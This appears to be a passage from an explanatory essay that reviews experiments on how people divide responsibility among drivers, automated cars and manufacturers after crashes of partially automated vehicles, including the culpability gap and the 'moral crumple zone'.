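| Short, unintended | Thinking about what to have for dinner |
| Long, deliberate | Reading news articles on the car's screen |
| Long, unintended | Daydreaming about holiday plans |

Participants first rated, out of 100, how aware Robyn would be of the situation and how able to take control and deal with it. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident.

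The participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and each ten-point drop in perceived awareness lowered perceived ability to take control by 4.5 points. Distraction also directly lowered perceived ability by nine points, so the total drop was about 23 points.

However, perceived ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. The table shows the main estimates from the researchers' model.

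| Comparison | Change in responsibility rating | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted driver instead of an attentive one | +10.2 | 0.3 to 21.5 |
| Long distraction instead of a short one | +3.8 | −0.5 to 7.6 |
| One more point of perceived ability | +0.07 | −0.07 to 0.23 |
| The car instead of the driver | −65.4 | −80.0 to −50.7 |
| The manufacturer instead of the driver | −55.6 | −70.4 to −36.2 |

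The interval for ability rules out a large effect. Even at its upper end, a 23-point loss of ability would lower the driver's responsibility by only about five points, half the amount that distraction added.

Participants also held a driver whose mind had wandered about as responsible as one who had chosen to look at a screen. The difference was around four points and could be due to chance. The comparison between long and short distractions is less reliable, because Beckers and colleagues class the daydream as a long distraction but their paper describes it as lasting "a few seconds".

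### Whether the participants were wrong

Beckers and colleagues see a mismatch between ability and blame, which they call a *culpability gap*. They follow the principle of Flemisch and colleagues that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability. They argue that some of the responsibility should move to the automation or its manufacturer, because long periods of supervising a car make drivers less able to take over. Participants in their study did not shift responsibility this way. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have given the manufacturer more responsibility without giving the driver less.

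In most of their written reasons, participants said that the driver had chosen to buy or drive this kind of car, was supposed to supervise it, or should have expected it to fail at some point. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held the driver less responsible. Participants who said that a car is only a machine, and so can't be to blame, tended to give both the driver and the manufacturer lower ratings.

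Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, notes the apparent oddity that distracted drivers seemed less able to prevent the crash but got more of the blame. This makes sense for the driver who was reading the news, because she was less able to prevent the crash as a result of her own choice, and tracing her responsibility back to that choice gives a reason to blame her more.

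Tracing is less convincing for the driver who was thinking about dinner. She didn't decide to stop paying attention, and driving a Level 2 car isn't careless in itself. Tracing gives no reason to blame the attentive driver, who did what she had agreed to do. Participants rated her about ten points less responsible than the distracted drivers, but the large gap between the driver and the other two parties did not change significantly.

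The case of the attentive driver is therefore the best evidence that people blame drivers too much. But the story doesn't explain why she failed to take over even though she was watching the road, and some participants may have assumed that she had time and didn't try.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately left "responsible" broad enough to cover causing the crash, having the job of preventing it, being legally liable and deserving moral blame. A participant could give the driver 90 out of 100 because supervising was her job and still think she deserved little blame.

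### When the car makes a mistake too

Robyn's car detected that it couldn't handle the situation and requested a takeover, so participants may have thought only the driver had done something wrong. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) looked at cases in which the car clearly makes a mistake too. In their stories, a car with a main driver and a second driver kills a pedestrian. The second driver's job is to monitor the main one and step in when necessary, and either can be a person or a machine.

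In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the second driver for this, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver doesn't step in, so both make a mistake. When the main driver is a machine, this closely resembles a silent failure at Level 2.

When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants in all five studies rated the person as more to blame. The size of the difference varied a lot.

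| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short stories about two-driver cars | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Similar stories, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Stories with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

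The fifth study is the best guide to American opinion, and it found only a small difference, about 68.5 points for the human and 66 for the machine. Awad and colleagues warn that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car make mistakes. The fifth study only weakly supports this warning, and the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did put a third of the fault on the company.

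In the first study, the effect on how people judged the machine was stronger. A machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian got 68 points if its backup was another machine but 57 if its backup was a person, even though the main machine did the same thing in both cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

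People don't seem to blame a driver more just because she had the last chance to prevent the death. The second driver, who had that chance, received slightly lower ratings than the main driver in some studies and slightly higher ratings in others.

People may also expect more of professionals. *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied public comments on the Uber crash in Tempe and then ran an experiment with similar stories. People held a test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but held an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally responsible. This equal split is far from the 56-point gap in Robyn's case, probably in part because the automation malfunctioned in these stories.

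Some of the commenters argued that anyone would get bored and lose concentration in such a car, while others thought the test driver could have stayed attentive. In their experiment, the researchers described the driver's error in one of these two ways, but the choice of description made no significant difference to the ratings. Similarly, Robyn was not judged more leniently for mind-wandering.

### Missing pedals and missing seconds

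None of these experiments compared a driver who had two seconds with one who had ten. Robyn has to take over "immediately", but participants had to guess how many seconds that meant. The closest evidence comes from stories that vary whether the person can control the car at all.

People do excuse drivers who lack controls. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which the public shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the person inside had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises an experiment in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the humans had less control.

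However, people don't fully excuse the driver. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), a study of undergraduates, 37.4% blamed the driver even when the car was fully automated. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three directly controlled the vehicle that injured a pedestrian, but participants held the users of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, even when those users weren't in the car.

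People expected these users to have foreseen what could happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control. Robyn's critics similarly said that she should have expected the automation to fail. If blame depends on what someone should have foreseen before setting off, the number of seconds she had to take over may hardly affect it.

People may also overlook a shortage of time. It is less obvious than a missing steering wheel, because a driver with a wheel and two seconds to use it looks as if she could have done something. Schlosser distinguishes between having an ability and having a chance to use it, and many participants may have considered only the ability.

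An experiment could test these explanations by telling the same story with two, seven and twenty seconds of warning. People who accept the principle of fair opportunity should blame the driver more as the warning gets longer. The researchers could also tell half of the participants how long drivers usually take to respond, because someone who accepts the principle may still blame a driver who had two seconds if they wrongly believe that is plenty.

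### People who judge their own role

Some recent studies ask people about responsibility in a role they might have themselves. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about crashes involving automated ambulances, and told them to assume that nobody on board had to touch the wheel or pedals. Even so, 21 held the onboard crew most responsible for a crash in ordinary driving, and 19 did so for a crash on an emergency run. Only eight and nine, respectively, chose the automated system or its manufacturer.

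The respondents trusted the ambulance less on emergency runs and felt more anxious about it, but 30 of the 34 blamed the same party for a crash on an emergency run as in ordinary driving. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility. An emergency run might leave less time to react, so this could mean that time pressure doesn't change whom people blame. But the survey didn't describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have stepped in. The questions about ordinary driving also came first, which may have encouraged people to repeat their answers.

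One respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the automation was on. Few of the others commented on responsibility, so it is hard to know how many shared this view.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports that, with one type of partial automation, drivers who took longer to react possibly felt more responsible. The researchers suggest that people notice their own interventions more when these are late or large. They found the pattern while exploring the data and treat it as tentative. If the pattern is real, drivers who had too little time could blame themselves for a delay that others should excuse.

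People who supervise other machines don't readily shift responsibility either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects human oversight, 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Their ratings of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not differ between experimental conditions.

### Popular blame and fair blame

These studies are good evidence of the blame that drivers can expect from other people. Whether drivers deserve it depends partly on what people can do in the time available, and the participants may have been wrong about that. Of the 250 people who read about Robyn, 201 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. The researchers didn't tell them how hard it is to supervise one, and don't know whether telling them would have changed their ratings.

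The public's blame can also depend on things that seem irrelevant. It is hard to see why a machine that makes the same mistake with the same result should be less to blame because its backup was a person. People may be dividing a fixed amount of blame between the two drivers, but moral blame is not a fixed amount.

Philosophers rely on intuitive judgements about cases such as John and the sharks, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the public's judgements altogether. But philosophers' cases are useful because they include the relevant facts. The story about Robyn omits how many seconds she had, so readers' judgements can't show how few would excuse her, however many people read it.

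The public's blame still has practical effects. Awad and colleagues recount that before the 1960s, American carmakers had little liability for injuries to people in their cars, because crashes were blamed on careless drivers. The carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect occupants in a crash.
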